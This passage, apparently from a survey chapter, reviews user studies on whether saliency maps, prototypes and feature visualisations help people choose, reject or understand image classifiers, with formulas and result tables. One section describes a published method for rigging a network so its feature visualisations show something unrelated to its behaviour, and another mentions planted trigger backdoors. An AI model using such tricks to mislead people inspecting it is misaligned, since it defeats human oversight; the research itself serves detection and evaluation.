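$$\text{accuracy}_1-\text{accuracy}_2=d\,(r_1-r_2)$$

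Suppose two clothing models disagree on 10% of photographs, and one is right on 70% of these and the other on 20%. Their overall accuracies then differ by 5 percentage points. People who look at 20 random photographs will see about two that help them choose, while people who look at 20 on which the models disagree will usually see a clear winner. The side-by-side saliency studies often showed only inputs on which both networks agreed.

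The clothing experiment showed participants a separate set of prototypes for each checkpoint and left them to find the differences. Software could instead fine-tune two checkpoints on the few labelled photographs and show the unlabelled ones that they sort differently, such as a dress that one classifies as a top. The owner of the clothes would know at once which checkpoint was right. But these judgements are labels, which an automatic method such as CODA could use to choose the model. Prototypes are more valuable if they let people choose without judging examples one by one.

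Showing people only the cases where two models disagree can also hide a fault the models share, because they will often make the same mistake. If both bird classifiers had learned to rely on the coloured squares, they would agree on the marked photographs, and a person comparing them might confidently choose the better one when both should be rejected.

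## Rejecting a model with a known flaw

A person who is free to reject every candidate has to judge each model against some standard, not just against another model. To study this, researchers usually build a flaw into a model so that people ought to reject it. They can then count it as correct to refuse the model or to name the flaw, whereas it is hard to say whether a participant who distrusts an ordinary model is right.

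The usual flaw is a spurious signal, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays from one age group and trained a network to estimate age from the X-rays. Planting a signal in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so they checked. They took X-rays that the network had put in other age groups, added the tag, and measured how often the answer changed to the tagged group $j$:

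$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x_{\text{tag}})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for the original X-ray and $f(x_{\text{tag}})$ is its output with the tag added. A network counted as flawed if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score stayed below 0.1 for every age group and every signal tested.

### Huskies and wolves

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

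The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, so they don't count as non-experts. They first saw ten of the classifier's answers without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the regions that had most influenced each answer, and answered the same questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

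Before seeing any explanation, 17 students already distrusted the classifier. At least five of them didn't mention snow (own calculation), and perhaps distrusted it just because it had made two mistakes in ten. Recognising the flaw didn't always lead students to reject the classifier. After seeing the explanations, three students still trusted it but only two failed to mention snow, so at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

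Every student saw the explanations second, and there was no control group that looked at the plain photographs twice. Looking a second time, or taking the repeated question as a hint, may have produced some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since 13 more students mentioned snow after seeing pictures that pointed to it. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the experiment had no sound classifier for comparison. A student who came to distrust any model after seeing its explanations would have given the correct answer here.

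### Whether to recommend a model for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included a sound model in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognising animals. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's answers and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph.

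One flawed model had learned to rely on backgrounds, such as a canyon or a bamboo forest, and another had learned from mislabelled photographs. The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly than the one that relied on backgrounds, and most said they based their decision on its answers rather than on the saliency maps. They also used the answers to reject a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values, and one tested on breeds it hadn't been trained on. Anyone who can recognise a beagle can see that "pug" is the wrong label for it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the answers in a subject they don't know.

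The background flaw is the one that saliency maps should have helped participants detect, because in a separate test on a network that distinguished birds from dogs, all the saliency methods gave weight to planted backgrounds. Most participants who rated the background-reliant dog model noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part of the photograph they expected. Some still recommended the model, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the sound model's. The study had no group without saliency maps, so it can't measure how much the maps contributed.

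### When nobody mentions the flaw

The 2022 study added that control group. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and again asked them to rate models that recognised dog breeds. They explicitly told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's answers alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

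One kind was SmoothGrad. Another, influence functions, ranks the training photographs by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test photograph. The third was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A user collects examples of the concept, such as pictures with a tag, and trains a simple classifier to separate their internal representations from those of other pictures. The weights of that classifier form a vector $\theta$ that points towards the concept. If $h$ is the representation of a picture and $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, the sensitivity is

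$$\nabla_h f_k\cdot\theta$$

TCAV's sensitivity to a concept is positive if moving the representation towards the concept raises the class score. TCAV can't reveal a tag unless somebody thinks to test for tags.

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
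| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale. Only people who saw TCAV and knew about the signal rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know about the signal.

That conclusion depends on counting only outright rejection as success. Among people who weren't told about the flaw, each kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With influence functions, the sound model's median was also 3, so those explanations may have just made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's median stayed at 4.

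TCAV's success is also less clear than it looks. People who knew about the signal gave both the flawed model and the sound one a median rating one point lower than people who didn't, so the gap between the models stayed at one point. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both models without helping them tell the two apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

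Tests without participants suggest why saliency maps are hard to use for this purpose. Adebayo and colleagues put a tag on dog photographs and scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A person who saw the tag highlighted could not have reliably told whether the network was using it, and might have rejected a sound model. The maps were also poor at showing reliance on a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

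*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general claim and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It bases this on a computed score of how well an explanation method detects them, not on a test with people.

### Two imaginary animals

People already have expectations about dogs and snow, so it is hard to know whether they learned something from an explanation or guessed it. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with Two4Two, a program that draws two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow range of leg positions the two are equally likely, which gives a network a reason to use other clues. Within that range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Peekies'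 blocks are also mostly cubic and Stretchies' mostly round, but only where the legs are enough to identify the animal.

Because the program can change one attribute without changing the others, Sixt and colleagues could measure what their trained network relied on. Changing the leg position reversed its answer for 41.7% of pictures, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. The figures for shape and background are close, but only changes in shape moved the network's score in a consistent direction. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered, while background and posture did not.

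The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change to move the network's answer. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn any internal representation back into a picture. If $\varphi(x)$ is the representation of a picture and $w$ the weights that the network uses to score it, the changed picture is

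$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A third group saw concepts that software had discovered automatically, each displayed as highlighted regions in several pictures.

All the participants held an academic degree. They watched three short tutorial videos, then judged each attribute as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 of 240 participants remained.

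| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Neither explanation did significantly better overall than the sorted pictures. Concepts did much worse than guessing, partly because a highlighted animal has a colour, a shape and legs, and the highlight doesn't show which of them matters.

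But counterfactuals had an advantage that the overall score does not show. Colour was the hardest bias to find in the sorted pictures, and counterfactuals raised the share of people who found it by 23 percentage points. They also made people worse at judging the background, because the generated pictures changed it very slightly and some people took this as a sign that it mattered. Somebody looking for a hidden flaw might accept a few false alarms to find it. Sixt and colleagues did not include the comparisons for single attributes in their preregistered plan, so these are weaker evidence than the overall result.

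The questionnaire named colour as a possibility, so these participants didn't have to think of it themselves, and neither did the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues told about the signal. Sixt and colleagues also didn't ask participants to decide whether to use the network, because people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Looking for flaws in prototypes and synthesised images

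A saliency map can show reliance on a tag only if someone picks an image with a tag. Prototypes don't have this limitation, because the model's stored examples may include the tag. The clearest test is the bird classifier that had learned to rely on coloured squares. Donnelly and colleagues went through its 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that were clearly about the squares.

Donnelly and colleagues reported removals for 31 of the 51 people who finished. They rejected the other 20, either for finding no more than two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two that came from unmarked photographs. Because they selected people partly for having found the flaw, the results can't show what share of people would find it. Only four of the 51 earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes.

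Participants removed about 81 prototypes on average, three times the 27 clear cases. The screening allowed this because it didn't penalise people for removing harmless prototypes that came from marked photographs. But the list of 27 was also incomplete. After one participant had removed all of them, the corrected model still had seven prototypes that mostly showed squares.

Removing the flaw did not make the classifier more accurate on photographs without squares. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The participants had good reasons for their choices, but a model without visible flaws doesn't necessarily perform better.

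Synthesised images could in principle reveal a flaw that no available photograph exposes. In 2023, Stephen Casper and others tested this by planting 12 triggers in an image network. Each trigger, such as a small patch in an image, makes the network give a particular wrong answer. People looked at images synthesised from the network by different methods and tried to pick the trigger from a list of options. None of the methods made the triggers reliably recognisable, even though people didn't have to think of the possibilities themselves.

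### Knowing the subject

Non-experts who know their subject are well placed to see that a model relies on the wrong thing, but they can also trust a picture too much. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend or reject hypothetical models, all described as 97% accurate. The models distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from viceroy butterflies, or pneumonia from a collapsed lung in X-rays. The researchers taught both groups to tell the species apart but taught only the students to tell the sexes apart, so the students knew more about that task and the doctors knew more about the X-rays.

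Each explanation combined a hand-drawn saliency map with a faithfulness score. The map highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one. The score was either very high or very low, and a low score meant the explanation misrepresented the model. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

When the faithfulness score was high, doctors rated the X-ray models 1.81 points higher if the map highlighted the relevant part of the lung. When the score was low, the difference was still 1.11 points, although the map gave little information about the model. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were more important than "any F value stats". This resembles the belief bias that González and colleagues found among crowd workers, but here it affects experts.

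Han and colleagues also conclude that people without knowledge of the subject rely on the faithfulness score. The evidence for this is thin, since only one of four comparisons was significant, and for students looking at X-rays the score made almost no difference. Relying on the score isn't obviously right either, because a low score is a reason to ignore the map but doesn't make the model worse.

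### Why rejection is a different task from ranking

A person can reject a model after seeing one disqualifying sign, but choosing the best of several sound models requires knowing how they differ on the task. Suppose one of four candidates relies on a hospital tag and the other three are sound. A person who spots the tag and then guesses among the rest finds the best model 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing among all four. If none of the four has a visible flaw, being able to spot flaws doesn't help. Participants in the clothing experiment could rule out the checkpoint with a single prototype in this way, but they still had to decide how much detail the task needed.

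People can also fail to reject a flawed model and still rank it below a sound one. The SmoothGrad groups in the 2022 study gave the flawed model a neutral 3, which counts as a failure to reject it, but they gave the sound model a 4. That difference might have been enough for them to pick the sound model if they had been choosing between the two. A warning that lowers every rating by a point can turn a neutral rating into a rejection without changing which model is rated higher.

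## Whether people understand prototypes and feature visualisations

A person might choose the right model without understanding the models well. Researchers who want to measure understanding usually ask questions about a single network instead. In many of these tests, people study pictures from the network, then predict how it will respond to a new photograph.

A correct answer is evidence of understanding only if people couldn't have reached it just as easily without the pictures. They might recognise the main object in a photograph and assume that it matters. They might also go by their own idea of the right answer, like the people who had to predict the answers of a poor question-answering model. A group that sees no pictures shows how far such shortcuts lead. If that group is right on a share $g$ of the questions, and people with pictures are right on a share $p$, then

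$$s=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

is a rough estimate of how often the pictures settled the answer. It assumes that people who learn nothing from the pictures do as well as people who never saw them. An accuracy of 67% gives $s=0.34$ if people without pictures are right half the time, but only about 0.18 if they are right 60% of the time.

### Predicting what activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict the behaviour of Inception V1, an image-recognition network also called GoogLeNet. In each question, participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activate one unit of the network and nine that activate it very little. They also saw two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it very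 little, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. The reference pictures were synthesised images in some questions and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in others. For lay participants, the researchers described the strongly activating pictures as a computer program's "favorite images".

| Test | Synthesised images | Photographs | No references |
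|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts, 18 references | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| 23 people, 18 references | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| 23 people, one reference | 64% | 73% | Not tested |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the synthesised images helped, but ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. Experts also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster when they saw photographs.

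The 82% comes from ten people who already knew about such networks. The second experiment is more relevant to non-experts, because 13 of its 23 participants were lay people. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the ten experts ($p=0.44$). With groups this small, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that people need technical training to read these pictures.

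A correct answer here shows that a person can see which photograph belongs with the references, which may require little knowledge of the unit. When the references were photographs, both they and the correct answer came from the 200 or so that activate the unit most. If most of those show dogs, a person can pick the photograph with a dog in it without knowing whether the unit responds to the snout, the fur or the grass. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like an unfair advantage, but reply that explanations are meant to be informative about ordinary photographs anyway. They also admit that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not see how the participants had made them. They warn that the task can't show whether the pictures would help people compare different networks.

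### Covering part of the photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task that is harder to solve just by recognising an object. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog, for example, both copies show the same dog, so noticing that the reference images are also of dogs isn't enough. Participants have to work out which part of the picture activates the unit.

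Four groups of 50 Mechanical Turk workers each saw a different kind of reference, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. People were right 67% of the time with synthesised images, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Without references, they were right 60% of the time. The pictures therefore determined the answer in roughly one case in six (own calculation). The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers, so the low scores don't come from carelessness or lack of training.

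People who saw no references were still right 60% of the time, which shows that a shortcut was still available. Zimmermann and colleagues tried several rules that use only the two copies. Choosing the copy that hides less of the most prominent object was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area, such as blue sky. Both rules came within four points of the accuracy of people who had seen references.

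The true benefit of the references may be even smaller than the difference between 67% and 60%. Workers with references had to get a whole block of practice questions right before they could continue, but the group without references didn't, because its practice questions had no obvious answer. This filter may have removed some weaker participants from the four groups with references and not from the comparison group.

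### More networks and less extreme photographs

A person choosing among models has to read pictures from several of them, so it matters whether some networks are easier to understand than others. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with two different photographs on nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

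With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Two of the nine networks had no generally accepted method for synthesising images. For the other seven, people were less accurate with synthesised images than with photographs, and their accuracy tended to fall as the networks got better at classifying photographs. Someone who picked the network with the clearest feature visualisations could therefore easily pick one of the less accurate networks.

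These scores come from people who were good at the test. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded about 43% of the answers (own calculation), mostly because participants failed quality checks. One check removed anyone who hadn't got all the practice questions right by the second attempt. This excludes inattentive workers, but also people who were trying and found the pictures confusing.

The most important result is that people did much worse when the two new photographs were slightly less extreme. Until then, these had been the photographs that activate the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced them with photographs such as one at the 99th percentile, which still activates the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. The units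 that had been easiest to understand before were not reliably the easiest afterwards.

People had learned what the unit's strongest responses look like, but could infer little from this about its other responses. The researchers considered whether the harder photographs might trigger a different behaviour that the references couldn't have shown, but found that activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak, which makes that unlikely. Ordinary responses matter more for choosing a model, since few of the photographs a user wants to sort will be among the most extreme for any given unit.

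Language-model researchers face the same problem when they describe a feature by the passages of text that activate it. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. One of the researchers scored how well he could explain the features and the network's individual neurons. He used passages from across the range of activation, not only the strongest. The median feature scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron 0. This suggests that what researchers choose to display matters as much as how they display it. But one expert gave all the scores, so they don't show what a non-expert would understand from the same passages.

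### When the picture itself is wrong

All these tests assume that a feature visualisation tells the truth about the unit and ask whether people can read it. *Don't trust your eyes* describes ways to alter a network so that its visualisations show something unrelated to what it does with photographs. Suppose one unit, $F$, responds to feathers and another, $D$, responds to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and combine the three into a new unit $A$:

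$$A=\max(0,\;D-ME)+\max(0,\;F-M(1-E))$$

Here $M$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. While someone is synthesising an image, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and the result shows a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because synthesised images start as random noise and never look much like photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a different method to make all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

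A participant who concluded from the doughnut picture that the unit detects doughnuts would have read the picture correctly but been wrong about the network. This matters to a buyer who relies on pictures produced by the seller's own network, but most networks contain no such trick, so the researchers also examined an unaltered one. They synthesised an image for a class such as "cat" and compared the activity it caused with the activity caused by photographs of cats. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two were no more alike than the activity caused by photographs of different classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. The network classifies the synthesised image correctly, but processes it largely differently from a photograph.

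They also prove a general limit. A feature visualisation approximates the input $x$ at which a unit's activation $f(x)$ is highest, and researchers sometimes add the input at which it is lowest. Two units can share both of these pictures even though one responds strongly to almost every photograph and the other to almost none. Without further knowledge of the unit, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the two extremes, which may be wrong by as much as

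$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof concerns what is guaranteed in the worst case. Visualisations of real networks carry some information, since Borowski and colleagues' participants did better than chance with them. But the proof helps to explain why that information was of so little use once the photographs were less extreme.

The clothing prototypes are less prone to this problem, because the prototype is the only information about the photograph that the rest of the network receives. But a separate decoder produces the picture that people see, and a decoder trained badly, or trained to mislead, could produce a shoe for a prototype that represents shirts.

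### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether prototypes and other explanations help people judge a network's predictions. It recruited 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each of 19 studies. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The studies compared ProtoPNet's prototypes, Grad-CAM's saliency maps, similar maps from a network called BagNet, and the prototypes of ProtoTree, a network that arranges them in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the photograph contains a particular prototype.

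In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers to the same photograph and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the class names in the main studies, and most of the studies used bird species, which few participants could have identified unaided. The table gives the results for birds. Its last column covers photographs that the network had classified correctly, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

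| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Across these four studies and two more with everyday objects, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is mistaken. The studies can't quite show this effect, because no group judged predictions without explanations. People who know nothing about a bird or a network might say "probably right" 60% of the time even without seeing an explanation.

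The gap between the first two columns is more informative. For ProtoPNet it is about 20 percentage points, so the prototypes helped people somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones. For ProtoTree it is only 3 points. The ProtoTree participants understood how decision trees work, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly. They also saw a much easier version of the explanation, with only the last two steps to judge, because pilot participants had found the full tree overwhelming. It has 511 branching points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer.

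People did much better with Grad-CAM when they saw four maps together than when they saw one at a time, which fits the earlier finding that contrast helps. But they could often tell from the maps which answer the network had given without being able to tell that it was wrong. When the network was wrong, people picked the correct answer only 26% of the time. When Kim and colleagues asked which answer the network had given, people were right 54% of the time.

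The distinction task has a different shortcut with prototypes. ProtoPNet's prototypes for a species come from photographs of that species. A person can pick the right answer by finding the prototypes that look most like the bird, as one would with a field guide, without knowing how the network compares them. A correct answer shows that the prototypes illustrate the species well, but not necessarily that the person understands the network.

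The same applies to explanations that show the most similar training photographs. In 2021, Giang Nguyen and others found that, for everyday objects, saliency maps were no better than these neighbouring examples at helping people judge a network's answers. In 2024, they found that people relied less on the network and made better decisions when they saw neighbours from several likely classes instead of only from the class the network had chosen. This supports the idea behind the distinction task, since people can doubt an answer more easily when they see the alternatives.

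Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They rated it at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores. They still valued the explanations, even though these often hadn't helped them spot mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants would use it instead. On average, they wanted about 6% higher accuracy for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and about 11% for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars.

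### Whether the match looks like a match

ProtoPNet's comparisons between parts of photographs make sense to people only if the parts the network scores as similar also look similar to them. Kim and colleagues had participants rate how similar the parts looked and compared these ratings with the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation between the two (0.06).

The evidence reported for a similar gap with ProtoPNet is weaker. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where negative values indicate agreement, and neither was significant. Both p-values match what only ten data points would give (own calculation). With so few points, a correlation of −0.52 is compatible with substantial agreement between people and the network.

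In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which different people use differently. They also object to the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around its prototypes. In one of their examples, the network was responding to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the foreground, so a viewer would have thought the network was responding to something sensible. They instead outlined only the areas where the activation was above 70%. Some of the misunderstanding in earlier studies may therefore come from how the researchers drew the prototypes.

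Davoodi and colleagues ask separately whether a prototype is clear, whether it resembles the region it matches, and whether the final decision makes sense, because a network can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a prototype may clearly show a beak while the network matches it to a wing. To test clarity, they trained seven methods on pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two prototypes from different methods was better.

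Their instructions define a good prototype as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. No answer is correct or incorrect, so the test measures whether a network's prototypes agree with people's expectations. By this standard, a prototype that clearly shows a coloured square in the corner of a bird photograph is a bad one. Yet it would be the most useful prototype for a person deciding whether to reject a bird classifier that relied on those squares. A network that relied on the squares but whose prototypes showed beaks would win the comparison.

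### One picture or several

Even a faithful prototype can leave people unsure what it stands for. A patch of blue wing might represent the colour, the shape of the feathers or the texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, deal with this by letting several training patches represent the same prototype. In ProtoPNet, a prototype is one point in the space of representations. In their version, called ProtoConcepts, it is a ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$, and the similarity of a patch $z$ to the prototype is

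$$g\big(\max(\|z-c\|,\,r)\big)$$

where $g$ decreases with distance. Every patch inside the ball has the same similarity, so the network treats them as equally good examples and any of them can illustrate the prototype. Training penalises large balls, which should keep the examples alike, and it encourages several prototypes to lie close to each training image, so that the balls aren't empty. If all the patches are the same blue but come from wings, backs and tails, a viewer can infer that colour is what matters.

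In a user study where guessing would have been right 50% of the time, people did better than guessing when they saw several pictures per prototype, but not when they saw one. This doesn't by itself establish that several pictures are better than one, because two groups with close scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. Several pictures also make it more likely that at least one resembles the photograph in question, so people may do better without having identified the feature the pictures share. Still, the result agrees with Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants did better with nine references of each kind than with one.

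The clothing display might benefit from the same change. It shows one decoded picture per prototype, which for a coarse checkpoint is a blurry average of several garments. A few photographs assigned to the prototype would show that it covers both shirts and dresses, so people wouldn't have to infer this from a blurry picture.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

In the "Guess who?" study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, the same people named classes of everyday objects from ProtoPNet's prototypes and from ProtoTree's. They were 98% accurate with ProtoPNet's prototypes but only 55% accurate with ProtoTree's. They rated 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes as fully useful, compared with 20% of ProtoTree's.

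People can sometimes guess the answer in this test from the background alone. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the snowmobile class show only the surroundings, and a person who sees snow and knows the ten options can guess "snowmobile". That guess is right whether the network relies on the vehicle, the snow or both, so it doesn't show that the person knows what the network relies on.

ProtoTree's low score is also hard to interpret, because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes. Those near the top of the tree separate large groups, and only the last few are specific to the answer. Someone who sees a path of prototypes that looks like an aeroplane until the final picture of snow may have understood every picture. The question makes sense only if every prototype on the path should resemble the class, which isn't how a ProtoTree works.

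Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained both networks on computer-drawn shapes, so they knew exactly what each class contained. In the simplest set, every class consisted of two shapes that appeared in no other class. ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, enough for one of each shape, but both showed much the same thing. One shape is enough to identify the class, so the network didn't need to learn the other. In a harder set, where the classes shared shapes, ProtoTree recognised one class by the absence of two prototypes from the other classes.

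People who took ProtoPNet's prototypes as a description of the class would therefore wrongly think that the class contained only one shape, although they would be right about the network. The clothing models are less likely to leave things out in this way, because they are also trained to reconstruct the whole photograph. This training favours prototypes that include sleeves and collars, even when neither is needed to name the garment.

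## Why understanding a model and choosing one well can come apart

Understanding a model means being able to say what it represents or what it will do with a new input, while choosing well means picking the candidate that performs best on a given task. A person can succeed at one and fail at the other because what a model represents stays the same whatever it is used for, but the best choice depends on the task, the other candidates and, for the clothing checkpoints, how many labelled photographs the user has.

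### What a wrong choice costs

Choice accuracy records only whether people picked the best model. Regret records how much performance they gave up. If $A(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on the task and person $i$ chooses model $c_i$, then

$$\text{regret}_i=\max_m A(m)-A(c_i)$$

The next table uses invented accuracies for the four clothing checkpoints after fine-tuning on two labelled photographs per group. Two imaginary panels of 20 people each choose among the checkpoints.

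| Checkpoint | Invented accuracy | Regret, in percentage points | People in group P | People in group Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, early in training | 62% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| b, most detailed | 74% | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| c, intermediate | 82% | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| d, one prototype | 40% | 42 | 0 | 9 |

Both groups have a choice accuracy of 55%, but the average regret is 3.6 points in group P and 18.9 in group Q. Random guessing would give an average regret of 17.5 points, so group Q does slightly worse than guessing even though it picks the best model more than twice as often. If 20 other people all chose b, their choice accuracy would be zero, but their average regret would be only 8 points.

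Regret measures how much worse the chosen model is than the best available one. Someone who picks the least bad of four useless models therefore has a regret of zero, even if they should have rejected all four.

### Reading the pictures correctly and choosing badly

Imagine someone who reads every prototype of checkpoint b correctly. This person sees that T-shirts, pullovers and dresses have separate prototypes, and can predict which prototype the model will assign to a new photograph. The person also concludes, correctly, that b keeps apart everything the new groups require. Peng and colleagues assume as much about the original labels in their setup, which they write as

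$$I(X;Y_t)=I(Y_p;Y_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The equation means that the photographs $X$ contain no more information about the new labels $Y_t$ than the original labels $Y_p$ do. This holds for the clothes because each new group consists of whole garment types. A checkpoint that separated the ten types perfectly would therefore have all the information needed to sort the photographs into any such groups.

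So the person chooses b and, with the invented accuracies, loses 8 points. They make this mistake because they don't know that excess detail increases the number of labels needed. Pictures of prototypes can't show this, because it is a fact about how a network learns from a few examples.

A person can pass the usual tests of understanding, which cover what a finished model represents or will output, without knowing how accurate each checkpoint will become after fine-tuning. One could object that this person hasn't fully understood the model. But if understanding had to include that knowledge, it would include knowing which checkpoint to choose, and anyone who understood the models would choose well by definition.

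### Choosing well without understanding

A participant can also choose the right model without understanding why it is right. The clothing study taught participants to pick the display with the fewest pictures that still separates the groups. Someone can follow this rule without knowing why fewer pictures should help, but they can't tell when the rule stops applying, for instance because the user has labelled many more photographs.

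The error plot is a clearer example. It contains no information about garments, yet most people who saw it chose correctly on the two questions for which the most detailed checkpoint was best. Assuming that lower error is better was enough to answer those two questions, but not the one about the everyday grouping. People can therefore choose accurately because their assumption happens to suit the questions.

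### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

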